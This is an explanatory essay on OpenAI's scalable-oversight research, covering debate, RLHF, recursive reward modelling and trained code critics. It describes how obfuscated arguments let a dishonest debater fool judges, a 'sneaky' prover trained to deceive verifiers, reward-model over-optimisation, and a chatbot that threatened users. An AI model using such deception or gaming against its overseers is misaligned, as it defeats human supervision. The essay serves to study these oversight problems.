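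The researchers kept adding rules, and by the end of 2020 a debater could argue that an opponent's claims, even if true, didn't support the answer. Debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, because otherwise a dishonest one could keep returning to the same question. They also earned points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning. When only winning counted, a dishonest debater who called something 99.99% certain would usually beat an honest one who said 98%, since the event would happen 98% of the time. Judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them. A production team would have had to build and test most of these rules and screening tests before finding out whether debate improved a model.

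### Obfuscated arguments

One problem remained after all the fixes. In one example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but when she played the honest debater she could not find the mistake.

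Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), call this an obfuscated argument. It contains an error, and both debaters may know that its conclusion is false, but neither can find the error at reasonable cost. They also give a recipe for making one. Take a false claim, $F$. The dishonest debater picks some other statement, $A$, that as far as either side can tell has a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

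1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Together these steps imply $F$, so one of them must be false. The mistake is in step 1 if $A$ is false and in step 2 if $A$ is true, but nobody knows whether $A$ is true. The dishonest debater can defend each step in the same way with a new 50–50 statement, which gives four steps, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels, there are 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

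The honest debater can only guess which branch to challenge at each level, so the chance of reaching the false step is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a true statement and sides with the dishonest debater. The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound argument with 1,024 steps. The judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

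Checking every step of the arguments would settle a debate, but a lab with the resources to do that does not need a cleverly designed debate game. Both sides can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for errors.

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments did not look different enough from these to be reassuring. Some had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater at the end, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask of a layperson.

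The PSPACE result is much weaker once the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are the claims for which a debater could write out a complete proof that a judge could check with a small chance of error. Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the aim was an overseer who knows everything the model knows. But people often know things they cannot turn into a short chain of simple steps. An experienced physicist may see at once that an approach is wrong because it resembles a hundred others that failed, and a model that has learned from data probably knows much in the same way.

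This evidence is limited because, as Barnes told a reader who asked, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be beyond any real debater, but the team discovered that people could create the problem on demand, in ordinary English. Barnes thought amplification had an equivalent weakness, in which the overseer splits a question into parts, some of which the model cannot answer.

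### Does debate have to work without limit?

Leike, who took over the work at OpenAI in 2021, thought the problem mattered much less. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that recursive reward modelling won't scale indefinitely and doesn't need to. He argued that it only has to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, which can then help find something better. In 2023 he extended this argument to debate and amplification. He saw no good reason to have ever expected them to scale indefinitely, and didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds.

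Leike's case rests on the idea that judging work is usually easier than doing it. One of his examples is that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, may take more than a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate review committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But he concedes that work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to judge. Obfuscated arguments are work of this kind, and if they win debates, training by debate will reward the model for producing more of them. His reply is convincing for a model that has not yet learned to produce such arguments, but it is hard to predict when a model will learn to.

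Christiano was more pessimistic about the long run. In 2023 he thought neither debate nor amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were yet a practical problem for supervising systems modestly better than people, and he doubted they had much influence on what most researchers chose to work on. Christiano was one of the people who had described the problem, so his view counts against the idea that labs dropped debate because of it.

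### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to repair the theory with doubly-efficient debate, so called because both the honest debater's work and the judge's have to be feasible. They proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. Their protocols also cover procedures that involve chance, which the 2018 method for checking a long simulation could not handle. Under that method, a liar could choose a series of unlikely random events, each plausible on its own, that led to an absurd result.

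The proof assumes that the task can be written as a procedure of manageable length, with steps that people can judge reliably. The honest debater can carry out the procedure, compare it with the opponent's version, and point to where the two differ, which removes the need for unlimited computing power. The proof doesn't help with the physicist's hunch, because nobody has turned it into such a procedure.

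Irving and his co-authors addressed obfuscation directly in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate seems wrong, and the game continues from there.

The estimator can give every step of the obfuscated argument above a 1,023 in 1,024 probability of being correct, which is right for someone who knows that there is one error but not where it is. The dishonest prover doesn't know where it is either, so it has no estimate to challenge. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

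The most important assumption is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. Suppose all 1,024 steps are true and the conclusion depends on all of them. An estimator who again gives each step a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point each time, too little for the prover to demonstrate. But if the possible errors are independent, these estimates imply only a 37% chance that all the steps hold. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that holds up despite small doubts about its parts. Many good arguments do, because they draw on several independent lines of evidence. A long mathematical proof often doesn't, and neither does a claim that a large program contains no security holes.

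All these results treat debate as a game between players who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that debate is meant to train models, which have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. In their setup, a proposer labels a new case in each round, the two sides argue, and they learn only which label the judge thinks the debate supports, never the true label. The paper measures performance by how many cases the proposer labels wrongly.

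Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to get information from the judge learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also give an exact measure of how many mistakes the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters must make, provided the judge always applies a valid standard from a set the debaters know in advance.

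Their result about judges who make mistakes is more worrying for a lab. They construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge would make only $d$ mistakes, but $k$ wrong verdicts force at least on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes. If $d$ is 10 and $k$ is 100, that is on the order of a thousand. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every guess, a comparable problem would lead to not much more than a hundred. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they do not show that debate on ordinary tasks is this fragile. But human judges in the physics experiments made plenty of mistakes, and the earlier theory does not establish how much of that error a trained model would absorb.

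### What became of the work at OpenAI

None of these repairs existed when OpenAI's debate team broke up. Irving, the method's main proponent, moved to DeepMind in 2019, the year of the physics debates, and kept working on the theory there until 2024. Google DeepMind did not publish its experiment in training a large model by debate, on mathematics problems, until 2026, after he had left. Barnes and Christiano carried on at OpenAI for another year. Their December 2020 report, the last in the published series, left the problem unsolved. In it they suggested that machine-learning experiments or theory would be better next steps than more debates between people. Christiano left OpenAI the following month.

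The OpenAI project had tested debate on handwritten digits and with people, but it had not published any attempt to train a language model by debate. A team preparing the next release in 2021 would have found rules that were still changing, a known way for debaters to cheat, and no evidence that debate improved a language model, while RLHF had already worked on summaries.

Leike's preferred method, recursive reward modelling, kept one part of debate. One model might propose a plan while another points out its greatest weakness, and a person then judges how serious the weakness is. OpenAI tried going further in the early days of GPT-4, but only a little. Leike wrote in 2023 that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

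## Human feedback, the method from the same team that was adopted

OpenAI developed RLHF in the same years as debate and amplification, and largely with the same people. Christiano, Amodei and Leike helped write the 2017 paper that showed it working. Irving joined OpenAI that year wanting to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano also saw RLHF as preparation for amplification. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, while debate and amplification were still research projects.

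### From Atari to Reddit

The first RLHF paper, published in 2017, tested the method on simple tasks involving simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano had considered using a program to generate the feedback, which would have been enough to show that a model could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling, so the paper showed the method working with real people. The first amplification experiments, by contrast, had no human overseers.

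*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Labellers read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations, judging by cheerfulness in one experiment and vivid description in another. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one that had learned from an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews.

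That model was roughly a ninth the size of Curie, the GPT-3 model that Christiano later judged to be about a hundred times too small for debate and decomposition. Researchers could therefore get measurable results from RLHF years before they could have from the other two methods.

The method worked less well for summaries, where models trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy. In their summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences came straight from the source, as did 71% in their summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a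 summary was accurate.

This was a failure of human judgement as a reward, the kind of failure that debate and amplification were meant to prevent. But the researchers could find it by reading the summaries and fix it by managing the labellers better. They had been collecting labels continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to notice bad work in time, so they decided to collect labels in batches instead.

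Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made that change in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They also worked much more closely with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. The labellers agreed with the researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In 2019, labellers had picked the same Reddit summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, although they were choosing among four.

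Christiano led this project. The team fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning against it. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at about 65% even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which they had not been trained on.

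Part of the advantage over imitation may have come from better data. The imitation models learned from what Reddit users had written, while the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful paid labour. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to have labellers write an equivalent set of good summaries for comparison. They also found that optimising too much against an early version of the reward model made summaries worse, and that its scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. A lab could manage this problem by stopping the optimisation early.

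Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days on one training processor, which was a lot of computing for the time. Still, a labeller could read a Reddit post and two short summaries fairly quickly. In OpenAI's physics debates, the better judges had spent about an hour on each debate. At that rate, 65,000 judgements would take 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work for one person. Debate might have needed fewer judgements, but nobody had the data to say how many.

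The summarisation paper appeared in September 2020, and Christiano thought its result looked ready for production. Three months later, he and Barnes published the report on their debate project, which ended with the problem of obfuscated arguments still unsolved.

### A fault that customers could see

OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, which was not very good at doing what people asked. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, because writing prompts on the internet often appear in lists. Customers could get around this with carefully worded requests and worked examples, but they had to learn how.

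Some of Christiano's team started applying the summarisation work to this problem. Ryan Lowe, one of the researchers on the summarisation paper, came to lead the effort, which grew into a separate team. The result was InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists Lowe and Leike as the team leads.

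About forty contractors wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so they could produce a lot of data for the reward model with little work. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 prompts and needed no new labels. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

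The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 also got a prompt meant to make it follow instructions, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

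Ouyang and colleagues checked whether these results depended on their choice of labellers or prompts. Labellers who had not produced any training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also held up on prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3 models, which should have favoured GPT-3. InstructGPT still made silly mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several explanations instead of rejecting the premise.

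The customers' requests also help explain why OpenAI used this method and not a more elaborate one. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where no program can check the answer but a person can usually judge it by reading it. Only about 18% were for classification or answering questions, the tasks that standard benchmarks measured best. Adding a debate opponent for a request such as a story about a frog would have raised the cost and probably brought little benefit.

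The alignment tax was low too. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including translation from French, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining. They considered whether companies would use the method, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They also described RLHF as a building block for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, so OpenAI still included the longer plan when it described its work.

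Reinforcement learning took longer to reach customers than the InstructGPT paper might suggest. OpenAI later disclosed that two of the instruction-following models it sold, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human judgements selected the training data, but OpenAI used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Their successor, text-davinci-003, used both. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

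By then Irving had been gone from OpenAI for about three years and Christiano for almost two. RLHF continued after they left because other people were responsible for getting it into a product, and because each new version had a result that a successor could build on. There is no public record of anyone at OpenAI having a role like Lowe's for debate or amplification, and it is hard to see what such a person could have shipped in 2021.

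### Would it have happened anyway?

Some people in AI safety regret that RLHF succeeded because they think it made language models more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano's reply to them in early 2023 led to a long argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. To settle whether the work had done harm, they had to ask how much difference its authors had made.

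Christiano thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies could fix many obvious faults with cruder techniques. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but he also thought somebody would then be more certain to develop it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

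Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. He asked why, if RLHF was bound to happen, no other lab focused on building more capable systems had set up its own version in the years after GPT-3. Anthropic was the exception, but many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI. He also recalled that Christiano had earlier doubted RLHF would have such a large effect, because more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it if the lack of it were holding back commercial products. Other people defending the work had told him that it probably would not happen without them.

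Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He said the point of developing it early was to start on the next problem sooner and to steer companies towards a clean method in which they could change the reward. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its being a conversational assistant that was easy for anybody to use, released when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

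Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and said that Schulman would pretty obviously have built it or something equally good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because he was himself motivated partly by safety and might have stayed away if somebody had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

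Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of 200 to 500 billion dollars a year, so his 10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about whether imitation could have produced a successful chatbot. Habryka pointed to the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users and which, according to one outside guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF. This is thin evidence, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and another participant noted that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that well-made imitation models did not.

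InstructGPT is a better test, but only of part of the question. Labellers preferred the RLHF model about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. So reinforcement learning made a real difference, and "nearly as well" seems a little generous to imitation. But the preference rate does not measure how many customers would have avoided the weaker model, and OpenAI did sell models trained by imitation before it switched. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about bad answers. That would explain how Christiano could see small differences in ordinary use while Habryka saw a large one in the market.

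If Christiano is right, RLHF's advocates made it arrive earlier and in a better form, but the industry would have wanted it anyway. Its success and the same people's lack of success with debate are then both weak evidence about whether a few committed employees can get a lab to adopt a method. If Habryka is right, a small group of researchers changed what the whole industry did, and insiders can have enormous influence. But their method made a product easier to sell, and the same people at the same lab had no such effect with debate. Even on his account, RLHF benefited greatly from solving a problem customers already had.

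Debate and amplification did not get the same trial as RLHF, however. The team planned to start with RLHF, which took up much of its time on language models, including the slow work of building the infrastructure. It meant to build debate and amplification on that work, but Irving left in 2019, the year the team finished its first RLHF project on language models, and Christiano left within months of the summarisation paper.

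## Trained critics at OpenAI, 2021 to 2026

Leike took over OpenAI's alignment work in 2021 with a method he had helped to develop at DeepMind, recursive reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to extend human feedback to work that people cannot evaluate alone. Over the next few years, OpenAI's published work concentrated on using one model to look for faults in another's output, a part of the method that eventually reached customers.

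### A plan and its largest weakness

Recursive reward modelling trains a series of models. A person trains the first, $A_1$, by giving feedback on a task simple enough to judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps the person judge the work of $A_2$, which does a harder task. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps to train $A_k$. One of the paper's examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel before giving each reward would take far too long. But assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and most educated people could judge whether the assistants had done this well.

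The assistants together have to evaluate everything that matters. If none of them checks the pacing, training won't reward the model writing the novel for getting it right. Leike and colleagues also left open whether one model's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next, a concern that also applies to amplification.

Leike gave a simpler example when readers discussed the paper on LessWrong, under Vika's post *New safety research agenda* (2018). This was the example of a model that proposes a plan, $x$, and a critic that names its largest weakness, $y$, for a person to judge. Suppose the verdict is simply pass or fail, and write $\varphi(x, y)$ for "the plan passes despite this criticism". The planner wins if $\varphi(x, y)$ is true and the critic wins if it is false, so the planner needs a plan that survives every possible criticism:

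$$\exists x\,\forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

This has the same form as a debate in which Alice speaks once, Bob replies once, and the judge decides. Leike noticed the similarity, but said that in practice the verdict wouldn't have to be pass or fail, the person would be more closely involved than in debate, and the models wouldn't be limited to text.

The planner also gets no chance to answer the critic. If the critic says that a code change drops the check that cancels old sessions, the person can look and see, but they may be unable to tell whether two distant parts of the program will interfere with each other under heavy load, as the critic might claim. In a longer debate, the planner would reply and the argument would move to a narrower point. In recursive reward modelling, another assistant, trained earlier to judge criticisms of that kind, would help the person.

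Christiano said in the same discussion that recursive reward modelling fitted his general framework for amplification, although he understood that the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. He and Irving thought debate and amplification were so nearly equivalent that probably either both would work or neither would. If so, a lab could reasonably start with whichever version was easiest to build. Leike and his co-authors preferred recursive reward modelling because they thought that training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step might not be economically competitive with a method in which people only evaluate results.

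### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI's first large test of a trained critic used summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to answer questions about a passage and to criticise the answers. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and the question is about the setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game, since the narrator calls the king "Minecraft Steve".

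In the main experiment, labellers had to list every fault they could find in a summary. Half the time they also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. With this help they found about 50% more faults, and they took most of the faults they listed directly from the model's critiques.

Labellers who had the model's help could have been accepting bad criticism. To check, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of the flawed summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unassisted ones, so the help did not lower the quality of the criticism much, if at all.

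These are good results for a model trained only to imitate human critiques, with no reinforcement learning. But most of the additional faults were minor, and the task took people at most around ten minutes, so they did not need much help. Saunders and colleagues also did not train a summarising model on the assisted judgements, which is the step that matters for adoption, and listed this as possible future work. They had first tried helping people compare two answers, the kind of judgement RLHF uses, but found that experiment harder to work with and switched to fault-finding. In 2022, the paper therefore gave OpenAI evidence that critiques help people notice faults, but no evidence that they produce a better reward.

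The researchers also tried using critiques to improve answers directly, by having the model write an answer, criticise it, and rewrite it in response. With well-chosen critiques, this worked about as well as writing several fresh answers and picking the best, for roughly the same amount of computation. But writing several revisions without any critique and picking the best seemed to work better. A team interested only in better summaries would have had little reason to use a critic.

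Saunders and colleagues also worried about faults that a model can detect but not explain. They compared two ways of choosing between two of a model's answers. In one, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and the choice depended on how serious a person judged the criticisms to be. On summaries, the model's own ratings led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On two artificial tasks, adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices.

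An innocent explanation for part of the gap is that the model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and guess that the answer is poor without knowing what is wrong with it. But a critic can help only with what it can put into words. Debate has the same difficulty with the physicist's hunch.

### Levels of difficulty and planted flaws

In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) sorted tasks into levels. People can judge a level-one task reliably on their own. They can judge a level-two task with help from an assistant that does only level-one tasks. Writing a large program might be at level two, because people can check a bug once a model has pointed it out, even if they would never have found it. But proving that a bug exists sometimes requires a complicated test, which may itself contain mistakes. A person would then need a second assistant to check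 the first one's test, which would put the program at a higher level.

Leike thought level two alone would get researchers very far. He was much less sure about the levels above it, because people would have to rely on assistants whose work they could not judge directly. A model might learn to detect when a task was too hard for the supervision it was getting, and its behaviour on that task would then be unconstrained. He described all of these methods as ideas, and said nobody really knew how well they worked.

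Leike was most enthusiastic about a way to measure progress. Researchers would take a model's answer and make a second version with a planted flaw. They would show each evaluator only one version, with or without help from a critic, and see whether the evaluator found the flaw. An audience member objected that the critic might detect traces of the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, and his team later tested for it.

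### Superalignment and the silence about debate

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the technical problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could do much of the remaining work.

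This plan relied on scalable oversight to provide the training signal wherever people found the automated researcher's work hard to evaluate. The team also planned to study how training carries over to tasks that nobody can supervise, to automate the search for dangerous behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests detected them. Leike expected scalable oversight to provide much, but not all, of what was needed to align models of about human ability.

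The announcement prompted Wei Dai to write, in a LessWrong thread that month, that interest in debate and amplification seemed to have faded over the previous three years, at least outside OpenAI. He wondered whether obfuscated arguments were the reason. Leike's best guess was that few people wanted to run more experiments on toy tasks or with only human debaters, while models could still do little more than write critiques. He added that most people working on these methods rarely posted on forums like LessWrong, and that people at DeepMind and Anthropic were running early experiments on forms of debate.

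Leike's explanation fits what OpenAI had published. Its experiments with human debaters ended in 2020, and its next experiments used models to write critiques. If he is right, outsiders may have mistaken a lack of forum posts for a lack of work. But Leike offered the explanation as a guess, and he had long preferred a different method. He mentioned only one test of what models could do, a small attempt by OpenAI with early GPT-4, and gave no details.

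Christiano, however, wrote in the same thread that he thought many people were actively working on ways to break tasks into parts, and that this was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the labs. He saw less reason to do such work outside the labs, because it benefits so much from large models. If he was right, decomposition had become so ordinary that nobody announced it. This is hard to check from outside, and general use of decomposition is very different from training a model with the 2018 loop.

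Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, before the team published its largest experiment with a critic.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in programs that ChatGPT had written. Most of the examples came from the pipeline that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's RLHF, so the work was much closer to production than any of the company's earlier experiments in scalable oversight.

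In one example, the task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`, so it would also accept files in a separate folder called `/safedir-private`, a mistake that is easy to miss. CriticGPT quotes the faulty line, explains that someone could exploit it by giving a folder a similar name, and suggests a safer check. Someone who had missed the mistake could then confirm it in a minute or two.

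OpenAI trained the critic as follows:

1. A contractor edited a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if reviewing someone else's code.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program and tried to make sure that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The contractor compared several critiques of the program and rated them, including for whether they had caught the bug.
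4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings, then trained the critic against it with reinforcement learning.

The planted bug gives the contractor something definite to check. Without one, a contractor who reads an obscure criticism may not know whether it is right, or whether the critic has missed something worse. When the researchers collected ratings on unedited programs, contractors agreed with one another less, and training on those ratings produced worse critics. The team also tested an objection Leike had heard at his talk, that models could tell edited programs from untouched ones. Small models struggled to do this, but larger ones did steadily better.

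On programs with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On programs where the mistake was ChatGPT's own, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is probably more relevant to everyday use, but it comes from mistakes that a human rater had already caught, so these bugs were usually easier for people to find.

The human reviewers typically reported five years of experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the reviewers and the models to three things, in descending order of importance: the reviewers made fewer comments, sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, and faced some very difficult bugs. They said it was surely possible to find people who could beat the models, but they were comparing CriticGPT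 with the people who produced OpenAI's training data.

By a rough extrapolation, without training a model specifically as a critic, OpenAI would have needed about thirty times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data after human raters had marked that data as flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code. Even a lab that cared only about product quality would want to know about those errors, so the commercial case for critics was stronger than it had been for summaries.

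The main weakness was invented bugs. A longer critique usually catches more real problems but also contains more false ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages that the critique marks as faulty, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. Increasing $\lambda$ catches more bugs at the price of more false alarms.

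Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. When they started from the critic's draft, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. They mostly judged criticism, which is people's role in recursive reward modelling.

McAleese and colleagues measured how good the critiques were, but not whether ChatGPT would have written better code after training on ratings that contractors made with the critic's help. The summarisation experiment had also left out this kind of test, though McAleese and colleagues used a much better critic and more realistic work.

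### Solutions that are easy to check

OpenAI also trained models against one another in 2024. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover.

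Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had little time to check the helpful prover's solutions also judged them more accurately as training went on, which suggests that writing for a weak model can make work clearer for people. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because training had also made that prover better at deceiving them.

This game has more of debate's competitive element than CriticGPT, but neither prover responds to the other or points out the other's mistakes. The verifier also learns from known answers, so the method as tested cannot supervise work whose correct result nobody knows, which is what debate and amplification were meant to do.

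### The code reviewer in Codex

OpenAI released a trained critic to customers in 2025 as part of Codex, its system for writing software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. She and her colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

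The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, whereas most earlier attempts at automated review gave a model only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines of a login system may not notice that a program elsewhere still depends on the old behaviour. When the team gave GPT-5 access to the full codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved it further. In 2022 Leike asked how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if the evaluator is not allowed to run it. That question doesn't apply to the Codex reviewer, because it can run the code. Running the code is reasonable for ordinary software but would be risky if the code might escape its test environment.

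OpenAI decided that the reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. The team wanted comments that maximise

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is the harm that a correct comment would prevent, $V$ is the effort of checking it, and $F$ is the further harm done by a wrong one. Suppose a bug would waste 300 minutes if missed, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a wrong comment wastes another 20. A comment with only a 30% chance of being right is worth 90 − 10 − 14 = 66 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. A comment about a typo that would waste 5 minutes is worth 5 − 10 = −5 minutes even if it is certainly right, so the reviewer should leave it out.

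Trębacz and colleagues chose precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real bugs the reviewer finds). They thought developers would ignore the reviewer or turn it off if it was slow or raised too many false alarms, so they were willing to let it miss some bugs to keep developers' trust.

By October 2025, according to OpenAI, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (code changes submitted for review) a day. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Inside OpenAI, where it reviewed every pull request, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

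All of these figures come from OpenAI, and they measure usefulness better than safety. A developer may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one. People who react to comments may also differ from those who don't. Most importantly, neither the positive reactions nor the 52.7% figure reflects bugs that the reviewer missed. OpenAI says fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, which would be better evidence, but it does not give a number.

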